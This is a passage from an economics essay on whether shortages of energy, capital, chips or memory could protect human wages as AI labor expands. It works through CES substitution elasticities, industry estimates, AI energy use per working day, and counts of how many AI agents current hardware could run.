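$$Y = \left[(1-s)\,X^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + s\,E^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here E is energy, X is all other inputs combined, σ is the elasticity, and s is energy's initial share of costs. The formula measures output and inputs relative to their starting levels, so each begins at 1. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes a Cobb-Douglas function, the kind Barnett uses.

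Suppose energy starts with 5 percent of costs and its supply never grows, while capital and labor both grow tenfold, with AI counted as labor. The wage then changes by a factor of (Y/X)^(1/σ):

| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Energy's share of income | Energy that a day's wage buys, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.3 times as high | Falls by 3% | 1.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 8.9 times as high | Falls by 11% | 5% | 10% |
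| 0.5 | 6.9 times as high | Falls by 52% | 34% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.1 times as high | Falls by over 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.001% |

Energy's small share of costs is therefore a poor guide to how much a shortage could matter. At an elasticity of 0.2, almost all income ends up going to energy, because an extra worker or machine adds almost no output without more energy.

The rows differ even more if the other inputs keep growing. At an elasticity of 2, the wage never falls by more than 5 percent. At 1, output can grow forever, but each further tenfold increase in the other inputs lowers the wage by another 11 percent. Below 1, the wage falls toward zero and output has a ceiling, which is 20 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.5 and just over twice its starting level at 0.2.

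These results depend on energy supply staying fixed. If energy supply doubles while the other inputs grow tenfold, the wage falls by 31 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, instead of 52 percent. At an elasticity of 0.2, it still falls by about 99 percent.

### Which inputs belong together

With three or more inputs, a single elasticity is often too crude, so economists combine the inputs in stages, or nests, each with its own elasticity. The (KL)E form combines capital and labor first, then adds energy. The (KE)L form combines capital and energy first, treating a machine and its power supply as a package that workers can replace. The (LE)K form combines labor and energy first.

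The choice of nest matters for AI. The example above puts AI in the same nest as human labor, so an energy shortage hurts both equally. But AI is also a machine that needs electricity. If it belongs in a nest with energy, a shortage makes AI more expensive, and firms may hire more people in its place.

After the 1973 oil crisis, economists disagreed about whether capital could replace energy. Ernst Berndt and David Wood found in 1975 that energy and capital were complements in US manufacturing between 1947 and 1971, meaning that firms used less machinery when energy got more expensive. They also found that energy and labor were substitutes. Griffin and Gregory replied in *Intercountry translog model of energy substitution responses* (1976) that data from one country over a short period couldn't show long-run effects. They compared manufacturing in several countries and found that energy and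 capital were substitutes.

Berndt and Wood (1977), in *Engineering and Econometric Approaches to Industrial Energy Conservation and Capital Formation*, tried to reconcile the two results. In one example, they used 22 refrigerator models from 1976 to estimate that a buyer could cut a typical refrigerator's electricity use from 150 to 125 kilowatt-hours a month by paying about $460 instead of $425. The extra $35 of equipment replaces electricity. But expensive electricity also makes refrigeration more expensive, so people buy fewer or smaller refrigerators.

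Berndt and Wood estimate that in US manufacturing in 1971, a 1 percent rise in the price of energy increased the use of capital by 0.13 percent through better equipment, but reduced it by 0.44 percent because firms used less equipment overall. Griffin and Gregory had no data on materials, so their method missed part of this reduction. Correcting for this could lower their US figure from 0.13 to somewhere between 0.065 and −0.065.

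If AI behaves like the machinery of that period, expensive electricity would lead employers to use more human labor. Wages still might not be good, because the estimates are for a fixed amount of output, and a severe energy shortage would also reduce output.

### Estimates by industry

*Production Functions for Climate Policy Modeling* (Van der Werf, 2007) was the first study to systematically compare all three ways of nesting capital, labor and energy. It uses 1,024 yearly observations from up to seven industries in 12 rich countries between 1978 and 1996. The model that combines capital and labor first explains about 41 percent of the variation, compared with about a third for combining labor and energy first, (LE)K, and 15 percent for combining capital and energy first, (KE)L.

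When capital and labor are combined first, the elasticity of substitution between energy and that combination ranges from 0.15 to 0.62, with a US figure of 0.55. For Canada, the Netherlands, Sweden and the transport equipment industry, van der Werf can't rule out an elasticity of zero. When capital and energy are combined first, nearly all the estimates from the same data lie between 0.8 and 1.2. The order in which inputs are combined therefore changes the estimate more than the country does. Statistical tests also rejected some of the restrictions in the preferred version, but van der Werf kept them because climate models need constant elasticities.

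Koesler and Schymura (2012), in *Substitution Elasticities in a CES Production Framework*, use newer data from 40 regions and 35 sectors between 1995 and 2006. They add materials as a fourth input and fit the production function directly to the amounts of inputs and output, so they don't need price data. The table compares their elasticities between energy and the capital-labor combination with van der Werf's.

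| Industry | van der Werf | Koesler and Schymura |
|---|---|---|
| Food and tobacco | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Textiles | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Paper and printing | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Cement, glass and similar | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Basic metals | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Transport equipment | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Construction | 0.29 | 0.06 |

All of these are below 1, but the two studies differ on which industries have the most difficulty saving energy. Metals are the most flexible industry in one study and among the least flexible in the other. Koesler and Schymura's estimates for paper, cement and glass, metals, and construction are also too imprecise for the exact numbers to mean much. Their figure for agriculture rises from 0.08 to 5.2 when they require the results to satisfy the basic assumptions of a CES function.

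In the tenfold example, van der Werf's range alone implies a wage cut of anywhere from just under a third to almost the entire wage. The evidence is too imprecise to show how much an energy shortage would hurt workers, though it suggests that an elasticity of 1 is too high for changes within a few years.

### Why the long run looks different

Much of a firm's energy use depends on equipment it already owns. If gas becomes expensive, the owner of an old furnace can't make it efficient, but can choose a better one when it wears out. Economists call this putty-clay, because a machine's design is flexible until the firm builds it and rigid afterward. Casey (2017) uses a putty-clay model to match both the small short-run response and the larger long-run response of US energy use to prices.

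Suppose the price of energy doubles, new machines use half as much energy as old ones, and firms replace a tenth of their machines each year. Energy use falls by only 5 percent in the first year, for a measured elasticity of 0.07. After ten years, energy use has fallen by 33 percent, for an elasticity of 0.57. The elasticity eventually reaches 1, even though the technology for building new machines does not change.

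Van der Werf's method relates yearly changes in energy use to yearly changes in prices, so it mostly captures short-run responses. Comparisons between countries can come closer to long-run responses, because some countries have had expensive energy for decades and have built their factories accordingly. *Substitution and price elasticity estimates using inter-country pooled data* combines figures from several developing countries and the United States, and finds that a 1 percent rise in the price of energy eventually lowers energy use by 0.80 to 1.76 percent. If energy is 5 percent of costs, the elasticity of substitution is roughly 0.8 to 1.9, and the wage in the tenfold example would fall by only 4 to 16 percent.

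However, countries also differ in ways unrelated to energy prices. A country with cheap energy may attract aluminum smelters, which makes its industry look as if it had adapted its methods to the low price. Moving smelters from one country to another doesn't by itself reduce the world's energy use.

Over longer periods, expensive energy also changes what engineers work on. *Directed Technical Change as a Response to Natural Resource Scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2021) finds that the elasticity between energy and other inputs in the United States is very low in the short run. But energy-saving technology improved rapidly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the paper concludes that the economy can replace a significant amount of energy in the long run. *Finite Resources and the World Economy* (2021) uses a global version of the model, in which the share of costs that goes to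 a scarce resource stays fairly stable over time. An elasticity of 1 would produce the same result, so Barnett's formula may describe the long run reasonably well even though it fits year-to-year data badly.

This kind of progress has been slow and may hold back other kinds. Van der Werf estimates that energy-saving technology improved by 1.2 to 2.7 percent a year, which would double output per unit of energy in 26 to 58 years. In the tenfold example, doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling the energy supply. Hassler and colleagues found in an earlier paper, *Energy-Saving Technical Change* (2012), that when energy-saving technology improved faster, technology that saves capital and labor tended to improve more slowly. If this is because the number of engineers is limited, AGI could ease the trade-off by supplying more engineering labor.

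### Capital and labor

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor matters because AGI might add workers faster than anyone can build factories for them. Many economic models assume this elasticity is 1. Koesler and Schymura quote one article's name for this habit, the "idiot's law of elasticities."

*Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, by Havranek, Gechert and colleagues, puts the average elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.3 after correcting for problems in the published evidence. The 3,186 estimates it draws from 121 studies average 0.9, which the paper attributes to publication bias, the use of differences between countries, and methods that ignore how firms choose their capital.

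In an earlier version of the work, Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2019) attribute at least half of this reduction to publication bias. The Czech National Bank's *Death to the Cobb-Douglas Production Function?* explains that journals are more likely to publish estimates close to 1. If researchers get 0.2 from one dataset and 1 from another, and journals publish only the second result, the published average will be too high even if both studies are sound.

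The difference between an elasticity of 0.9 and one of 0.3 is large enough to change the outlook for workers. The earlier example, where AGI adds nine machine workers for every human one and capital doesn't grow, assumes an elasticity of 1, and the wage falls by 60 percent. At 0.9 the wage falls by 67 percent. At 0.3 output rises by less than half and the wage falls by 99.8 percent, because ten workers have to share the equipment that one worker used before.

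More factories can be built, so this fall would be temporary if construction caught up. But it supports Barnett's concern about the next 20 years. In the early years of AGI, a shortage of ordinary machinery could hurt wages much more than a shortage of land.

### When people are the scarce input

A low elasticity can also help workers. Suppose a shortage of chips keeps AI to a tiny part of the workforce, while capital, energy and all other inputs grow tenfold. Labor is now the input that stays fixed. If it starts with 60 percent of income, the same formula gives these results:

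| Elasticity | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 times as high | 2.5 times as high | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times as high | 2.4 times as high | 94% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 times as high | 1.9 times as high | Almost 100% |

Noah Smith's optimistic case resembles this table because only AI needs the scarce chips. An elasticity of 0.5 cuts the wage in half when energy is scarce for everyone, but more than doubles it when chips are scarce and energy is not.

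The gains in the table are probably too large, though. At an elasticity of 0.5, a tenfold increase in capital would reduce the return on capital by 98 percent, and investors would stop building long before that point. Wages could keep rising only if better technology made further investment worthwhile.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which only some workers stay scarce. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 but no physical work. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages in all other jobs are 34 percent higher. The model uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks, so cheaper office work makes electricians and builders more valuable. Their gains depend on the assumption that robots don't improve quickly, which would no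 longer hold with AGI.

### What models of AI assume

Growth models of AI usually need several elasticities. One describes how well a machine can replace a person at the same task, a second how well more of one task can make up for less of another, and a third how well labor and capital can make up for a shortage of resources.

| Model | Person and machine at the same task | Different tasks | Labor and capital versus a fixed resource |
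|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett | Perfect substitutes | Only one kind of labor | 1 |
| Korinek and Suh | Perfect substitutes once machines can do the task | Below 1 | 1 |
| Restrepo | Perfect substitutes at a fixed rate | Depends on the work | No fixed resource |
| Korinek and colleagues | 0.5 | 0.5 | No fixed resource |

Only the first two include a fixed resource, and both assume an elasticity of 1. If van der Werf's lower numbers are right, these models understate how much a sudden shortage would reduce wages. In *GATE*, users can set how well AI and human work complement each other but have limited options for how a fixed resource combines with labor and capital.

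The 0.5 in Korinek and colleagues' model is based on rather little evidence. They take it from a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo, who relied on a 2019 estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Korinek and colleagues mention that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. They also treat compute as ordinary capital, so their model can't show what a shortage of chips alone would do.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* combines labor, AI and other capital in nests. In its baseline, AI raises wages, and this reverses only if the elasticity between labor and AI is above a threshold that the paper calls empirically implausible. A simpler version of such a model shows what the threshold can depend on. If people and AI form one nest, capital joins at the next stage, and the amount of capital is fixed, then more AI raises the wage as long as

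$$\sigma_{LA} < \frac{\eta}{\kappa}$$

where σ_LA is the elasticity between people and AI, η is the elasticity between capital and the people-AI combination, and κ is capital's share of income. With κ at 0.4 and η at 1, the threshold is 2.5, which does look high. But if η is 0.3, as Havranek and colleagues' survey suggests, the threshold drops to 0.75, and AI could lower wages even if it was a fairly poor substitute for people. If AI can fully replace people at every task, σ_LA is infinite, and more AI lowers the wage for any value of η until capital catches up.

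### How far past estimates apply to AGI

The capital-labor estimates are the hardest to apply to AGI. They describe economies where a machine usually needed someone to run it, so buying more machines without hiring more people soon stopped being worthwhile. An AI that can run the machine is much closer to an extra worker than to extra capital. A historical elasticity of 0.3 may still describe how factories and workers combine, but it is very weak evidence of how well AI can replace the workers.

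The energy estimates may hold up better, since AGI will still need energy to melt steel and move goods. But they are based on much smaller price changes than the tenfold example requires. Energy would have to become 100 times as expensive compared with labor at an elasticity of 0.5, and 100,000 times at 0.2. Long before that, people would presumably have covered deserts with solar panels or stopped making many energy-intensive products. The wage loss of over 99.9 percent is better read as a sign of how sensitive the formula is than as a forecast.

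Physics could make energy harder to replace as efficiency improves. Berndt and Wood point out that if every input except energy were free, physical laws would determine the best way to design a production process. An economy with abundant AI workers and machines would be closer to that situation. It could make almost any improvement in efficiency, but once a process was near its physical minimum, more engineers or better equipment would save hardly any more energy, and the economy could save much more only by making different things.

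AI may also increase energy's share of costs, because computing uses a lot of electricity. If energy started at 10 percent of costs instead of 5, the wage in the tenfold example would fall by 72 percent at an elasticity of 0.5.

It isn't clear whether short-run or long-run estimates fit a very fast expansion better. At Binder's pace of roughly one doubling a year, capital would grow tenfold in a little over three years. Such a short period seems to favor the short-run estimates, but those are low partly because most machines in a normal economy are old. After tenfold growth, at least nine out of ten machines would be new, and their builders could have designed them for expensive energy from the start. The builders would have had only three years to invent better designs, so the amount of substitution would depend heavily on how quickly AI could do the research.

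## How much energy a person and an AI system need for the same work

People and AI both need energy, so whether a shortage helps or hurts workers depends partly on how much each uses for the same work. A common comparison between the human brain's 20 watts and the 700 watts that a single H100 chip can draw favors people too much, because it leaves out the rest of a person's energy use and the chip's ability to work on many tasks at once.

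### What a person uses

Someone who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, and the brain accounts for a fifth of that. Farms, food factories and kitchens use nearly as much energy again to produce and prepare the food.

*Providing decent living with minimum energy* (Millward-Hopkins, Steinberger and colleagues, 2020) estimates how little energy could give everyone in the world a decent minimum standard of living by 2050. This standard includes 15 square meters of housing per person, 50 liters of water a day, hospitals, schools, a phone, a laptop for each household and 5,000 to 15,000 kilometers of travel a year. It would require 15.3 gigajoules per person per year, or 485 watts continuously. National figures range from 13 to 18.4 gigajoules, mostly because climate and travel distances differ.

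The last column of this table spreads a year's use over 250 working days.

| What the figure covers | Average watts | kWh per year | kWh per working day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 | 175 | 0.7 |
| Whole body | 100 | 880 | 3.5 |
| Producing, storing and cooking food | 95 | 830 | 3.3 |
| Food supply, housing and hygiene | 190 | 1,670 | 6.7 |
| Decent minimum standard of living | 485 | 4,250 | 17 |
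| US electricity generation per person | 1,450 | 12,712 | 51 |
| All energy use per person in the highest-using countries | Over 6,300 | Over 55,000 | Over 220 |

The US electricity figure, which comes from Hunner (2026), includes the power that factories and offices use.

The energy that matters for a subsistence wage is the energy that goes into the things a person has to buy. Food, housing and hygiene take about 190 watts, and people survive on less, since average energy use in the poorest countries is below 160 watts. The 485-watt figure describes a better life than subsistence, but it rests on the optimistic assumption that the world replaces all its buildings with very efficient ones. With less advanced technology and somewhat higher consumption, Millward-Hopkins and colleagues get about 40 gigajoules per person a year, or 1,270 watts. Inequality raises the total further, as Millward-Hopkins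 argues in *Inequality can double the energy required to secure universal decent living*.

A person who loses a job to an AI still eats, heats a home and visits friends, and saves only the energy for commuting and perhaps for an office. Almost all of the AI's electricity therefore adds to what the economy already uses. Some comparisons count a writer's whole energy footprint for the hours spent on a page, and conclude that AI writes the page with less energy. But that whole footprint would be saved only if the writer were no longer alive. A society that keeps its unemployed alive can't make this saving, though Newman's "planetary overlord" could by no longer supporting people.

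### How many tokens make a day's work

Estimating the energy an AI system needs to do a day of human work requires knowing how many tokens the work takes, and nobody knows this number well. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first uses the speed at which people think, roughly 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. The second uses the number of tokens GPT-5 typically needed for a software task that takes a person an hour, which was 100,000 to 1 million, or 0.8 to 8 million for an eight-hour day.

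An AI agent works through a task in many steps and goes back over everything it has read and done so far at each one, so it processes far more text than it writes. It can store and reuse most of its earlier calculations, which makes tokens it has already processed ("cached" tokens) much cheaper than new ones. SemiAnalysis estimates that agent work with Claude Opus 4.7 costs $0.99 per million tokens on average, although the list price is $5 for new input and $25 for output. Examples from the firm's own analysts suggest that eight hours of their work takes $7 to $30 worth of tokens, or about 7 to 30 million tokens.

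Those examples led an energy engineer to make a large correction to an estimate of the worldwide energy demand of AI labor. The engineer had first assumed that each AI worker would use about 140 million tokens per working day at $5 per million, then changed this to about 10 million at $1. Because the model calculates energy from spending, the two changes together cut the energy per worker by a factor of about 70. In the revised model, a billion AI workers use around 5,000 terawatt-hours a year, 15 percent of the world's current electricity consumption.

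Even the revised figure could be far off for any particular job. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, followed 404 engineers at the software company JetBrains for five weeks. In weeks with similar numbers of submitted code changes, heavy users (the 90th percentile) used 39 to 240 times as many tokens as light users (the 10th). When an engineer doubled their own token use, they submitted only about 10 percent more changes. Part of the difference comes from work that never shows up as code, such as research and planning. Token use also varies by chance. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites tests in which the same model used up to 30 times as many tokens on one attempt at a task as on another.

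### From tokens to watts

Energy per token varies even more than tokens per task. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the energy use of a mid-sized open model on an Nvidia B200 chip. The chip used 0.15 joules per token in ordinary conversation and 0.31 when the model reasoned through hard problems. The reasoning answers were also 11 times as long, so each took 23 times as much energy.

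Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, measured the energy use of a whole server with two chips, including its processors, fans and power supplies. The server used 0.92 joules per output token when it handled up to 20 conversations at once, and 58 joules when it ran a single coding agent. A chip has to read the model from memory for every new token, but each read can serve many users at the same time. The lone agent also reread a growing amount of text and often left the chips idle while it ran tests. The server drew 1,406 watts on average and used 0.83 kilowatt-hours per task, or about 35 minutes at that power.

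AI companies rarely run their servers this way. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper from the climate software company Watershed, cites a finding that test setups overstate commercial services' energy use by 4 to 20 times. For large cloud providers, it suggests 0.32 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens of input and 0.96 per 1,000 tokens of output, plus 10 percent for cooling and other overhead. According to the paper, fixed rates like these may be too low for agents that have to keep track of a lot of text.

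Two heavy users have applied such rates to their own records to estimate how much electricity their AI use takes. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, estimates that he uses 1.3 kilowatt-hours on a typical day of programming with two or three agents at a time. Zeke Hausfather, in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*, counted 3.2 billion tokens over eight weeks and estimated that he used 3.0 kilowatt-hours a day (range 1.2 to 5.9), an average of 53 watt-hours per million tokens. Cached tokens made up 96 percent of his total, and text the model wrote made up 0.4 percent.

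The table puts these estimates on a common scale, using Hausfather's average for the analyst work and Watershed's rate for the two rows that count only output.

| Basis for the estimate | kWh per working day | Average watts over eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| Output at the speed of human thought | 0.25 | 32 |
| Analyst work at SemiAnalysis | 0.4–1.6 | 46–200 |
| Couch's day of programming | 1.3 | 160 |
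| Hausfather's average day | 3.0 | 375 |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | 0.8–8.4 | 110–1,060 |
| One agent with a server to itself | 11 | 1,400 |
| The engineer's model, from token prices | 20 | 2,500 |

Couch and Hausfather were working alongside their agents, so their figures could represent much more or much less than one person's work. The last row is probably too high. It implies about 1.2 kilowatt-hours per dollar of tokens, while Couch's records imply 0.075. Couch checked his figure against Anthropic's revenue, then about $10 billion a year, and found that it implied 85 megawatts for running models, close to an outside estimate of at least 80. The higher figure would imply about 1,400 megawatts, roughly what all of Anthropic's data centers could draw, including those for training.

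AI therefore seems to need roughly a few hundred watts for the office work it already does, though harder work could take several times more. A few hundred watts is somewhat more than a human body uses and probably less than a person needs to live decently.

For physical work, an AI system also needs electricity to run motors. A laborer can sustain only about 75 watts of mechanical power through a full day. Even an inefficient robot that drew ten times as much would use only 6 cents' worth of electricity an hour, at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour.

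### What electricity would have to cost

Suppose a person earns $20 an hour and an AI can do the same job. Electricity alone makes the AI as expensive as the person when its price reaches

$$p^{*} = \frac{w}{nE}$$

where w is the hourly wage, n is the number of chips the job takes and E is the power each chip needs, in kilowatts. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, writes that less than half of an AI data center's power reaches the chips, so an H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts in all.

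If one H100 can do the job, electricity would have to cost about $14 a kilowatt-hour to keep the worker competitive. That is about 180 times the 8 cents that large industrial customers in the United States typically pay. At that price, the electricity the country generates per resident would cost about $180,000 a year, more than four times what the worker earns.

If the job takes 100 chips, an electricity price of 14 cents per kilowatt-hour is enough to keep the worker competitive, and many households already pay more. But the worker would be competitive even if electricity were cheaper, because renting 100 chips costs far more than $20 an hour. The next table uses the average H100 rent in October 2026, $2.74 an hour, which includes about 11 cents of electricity.

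| H100s needed for the job | Rent per hour | Price per kWh at which electricity alone costs $20 an hour | Price per kWh at which the AI's total cost reaches $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.74 | $14.29 | $12.41 |
| 5 | $13.70 | $2.86 | $0.98 |
| 7 | $19.18 | $2.04 | $0.16 |
| 10 | $27.40 | $1.43 | Already above $20 |
| 100 | $274 | $0.14 | Already above $20 |

The price of electricity determines whether an AI system or a person is cheaper only in a narrow range, when the job takes about seven chips. If the job takes fewer chips, electricity would have to become extraordinarily expensive before the person was cheaper. If it takes more, the hardware already costs more than the worker.

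Hardware also costs more than electricity, however many chips the job takes. Renting an H100 costs $2.63 an hour, excluding electricity. Electricity would have to cost $1.88 a kilowatt-hour, over 20 times the industrial price, to match that. As Ostrovsky puts it, operators who are prepared to pay for chips will "probably be able to pay for power." They may still have to wait years for a grid connection, but a shortage of connections raises the rent on chips that already have power and doesn't necessarily make household electricity more expensive.

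### Whether the worker could live on it

At $14 a kilowatt-hour, the worker in the one-chip case keeps the job but can't afford a decent minimum standard of living. That standard takes 4,250 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about $60,000, and the worker earns $40,000 for 2,000 hours.

A higher electricity price doesn't solve this. Suppose energy is so expensive that the cost of the chips hardly matters, and competition keeps the human wage equal to the AI's energy bill. If the AI uses 1.4 kilowatts, an hour of human work always buys 1.4 kilowatt-hours, whatever the price. The worker needs the following amounts for each paid hour:

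- 0.4 kilowatt-hours for the food supply alone
- 0.8 for food, housing and hygiene
- 2.1 for a decent minimum standard of living
- 5.6 for the same with less advanced technology and somewhat higher consumption

If the AI needs 1.4 kilowatts, the worker's wage covers survival but not a decent life. If it needs only a few hundred watts, as current office work suggests, the wage may not even cover food. The example understates the worker's expenses, because it includes no children and no spending on land, materials or other people's labor. However, it assumes that fuel and heat prices rise as much as electricity prices, which they might not.

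The worker is much better off when chips are scarce. If an AI costs $2.74 an hour to run and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, an hour's work at the same rate buys 34 kilowatt-hours. That wage would still be miserable in the United States, but for reasons other than the price of energy.

### Changing the assumptions

More efficient chips make electricity costs even less likely to keep human workers competitive with AI. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) report that Nvidia's newest system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor from two years earlier when both run the same model. If the AI in the one-chip case improved that much, electricity would have to cost $77 a kilowatt-hour to keep the worker competitive. The new system also does 5 times as much work per dollar, so hardware and electricity costs per unit of work fall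 at about the same rate, and hardware remains the larger cost. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* advertises bigger gains for coding agents, with 30 times the work per megawatt and a 35-fold drop in the cost of a token.

A collapse in chip prices could make electricity the larger cost. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the rent on an H100 would have to fall 92 percent, to about 22 cents an hour. This could happen in a long chip glut, or once chip factories have caught up with demand. But an AI that needed one such chip would then cost about 22 cents an hour, so energy would become the main cost of AI only after AI had become far cheaper than the worker.

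AI might also need far more tokens for difficult work than for today's tasks. The average employee at SemiAnalysis uses just under 5 billion tokens a month, or about 240 million per working day. At the firm's estimate of the price, that costs around $235 a day, well above the $160 a worker earns in eight hours at $20 an hour. At Hausfather's rate, the electricity costs about a dollar. The price of computing, rather than electricity, would therefore protect a worker whose job took that many tokens for now, and that price has been falling quickly.

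Energy could still become scarce if there were enough AI workers, since there could be more than one for each person. At Couch's rate, a billion of them would use about 1 percent of the world's electricity, and 100 billion would use about as much as the world uses now. An energy shortage on that scale would come after AI had become cheap and abundant, and people would have to compete for power with machines that may need less of it to do the same work.

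## Chips and memory as the present limit on AI labor

How soon anyone could run that many AI workers depends mostly on the supply of chips and their attached memory. Both are scarce at the end of 2026, and Noah Smith's argument depends on this scarcity. But a shortage protects wages only while it lasts, and the hardware already on order could run a very large number of AI workers.

### What an AI chip needs

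An AI chip combines three products. The logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside it and hold the AI model and the text the model is processing. Advanced packaging joins the die to the memory through many tiny, closely spaced connections. Most leading AI chips use CoWoS, a packaging method from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and computers. If AI companies ran short of dies, they could outbid phone makers for them, but they can't get more HBM or packaging that way because they already buy nearly all of it.

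Prices are better evidence of a shortage than the 90 percent share. HBM has few uses outside AI, so AI companies would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. The market research firm TrendForce (2026) forecasts that sales of DRAM, the ordinary working memory that manufacturers also stack to make HBM, will rise 303 percent in 2026 to $618.7 billion. Memory makers can't quadruple their output in a year, so most of that increase must come from higher prices.

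The limit on memory also affects phones and laptops, because they need DRAM too and AI companies are bidding up its price for everyone. But a household can put off buying a laptop much more easily than it can put off heating its home or buying food.

Chip packaging capacity is expanding faster than memory production. TSMC could package roughly 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023 and about 70,000 two years later. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that new memory plants are not yet running and that Samsung expects DRAM supply to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. TrendForce expects prices to keep rising through 2027.

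### Why AI agents need so much memory

A chip can serve many users each time it reads the model from memory, but each user also needs a separate store of intermediate results from the conversation so far. The chip has to read that store again for every new token.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates memory use for Kimi K2.6, an open model that takes up 500 gigabytes. The data the model stores for a conversation of about 8,500 tokens takes up 0.28 gigabytes. At the same rate, an agent that keeps track of 128,000 tokens needs about 4 gigabytes. The model rereads this data for each token it writes, so writing 35 tokens a second requires reading about 150 gigabytes a second for each agent. One Nvidia GB200 or GB300 chip can read 8,000 gigabytes a second, enough for about 50 such agents, but real systems reached only about 30 percent of that speed.

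Epoch AI then estimated how much text all 3.4 million of these chips sold by the end of 2025 could write, if each request produced 1,000 tokens:

| Tokens the model reads first | Tokens written per second, worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

When a model reads 16 times as much text, the chips running it produce one-fortieth as much output. The same chips can therefore answer a huge number of short questions but run far fewer agents on long tasks, and those agents compete most directly with human workers.

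Agents are also taking over most of the traffic. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, cites figures from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Agents there used 7.3 trillion tokens, and people used 1.4 trillion.

Chip designers are adding memory quickly. In *Scaling the Memory Wall*, SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry a terabyte of HBM, about 12 times as much as an H100. The total speed at which AI chips can read from memory has grown 4- to 4.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. That is faster than their total computing power has grown, so this bottleneck should ease unless agents' tasks keep getting longer.

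### How many AI workers the hardware can run

In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers, with a range from 400,000 to around 300 million. It put the company's chips for running models at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, enough for between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and combining the two gave 19 trillion. If a day of human work takes 240,000 tokens, the speed-of-thought figure from the previous section, 19 trillion tokens a day is enough for 80 million workers. If it takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, as GPT-5 used on software tasks, the same supply is enough for 2.4 to 24 million.

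Measuring workers by brain compute gives a far lower number than the token method. If replacing a person takes 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, as in Restrepo's range, OpenAI's chips could replace only about 100,000 people at the bottom of that range and about 100 at the top. The token method is probably the better guide for office tasks, since AI already does many of them with much less compute than a brain.

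The 01.me blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates that there were 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. One of its methods divides AI providers' revenue, about $90 billion a year, by what a full-time AI worker using Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost, about $691 a month, and gets 10.9 million workers. This method measures how much AI work customers were buying, which could be well below what the chips could do.

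The most recent estimate is based on memory supply. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains that Epoch AI used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many GB300-equivalent chips manufacturers could build, then multiplied that number by how many agents each chip could run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts the result at 33–171 million agents using frontier models, or billions using efficient open ones.

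A week has 168 hours, so an agent that runs nonstop covers 4.2 forty-hour weeks. By hours alone, the 33–171 million agents would match about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, while the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same hardware could run 1.9 billion agents and match 8 billion full-time workers, roughly the world's population.

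The choice of model therefore matters more than the number of chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports only 30 to 60 million agents for Claude Fable 5, so switching to DeepSeek V4 Pro would multiply the workforce by at least 30. An employer who needs the better model can't switch, but many employers won't need it.

All of these counts also assume that every chip runs agents. AI companies use many of their chips for training and experiments. In 2025, OpenAI used about 44 percent of its compute to run models. Many other chips belong to companies that use them for other things. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30 percent of the world's AI compute that year. Data centers also may not be ready for all the new chips on time.

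Li and Bye calculate that if only a fifth of the compute served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. On recent trends, the leading developers would earn about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Prices would therefore have to fall, or much of the hardware would have to be used for something else. The revenue range fits the count for Claude Fable 5 if each agent brings in about $50 an hour. That is more than most people earn, but an agent that works several times as fast as a person would still cost less for the same work.

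### How soon AI could match the human workforce

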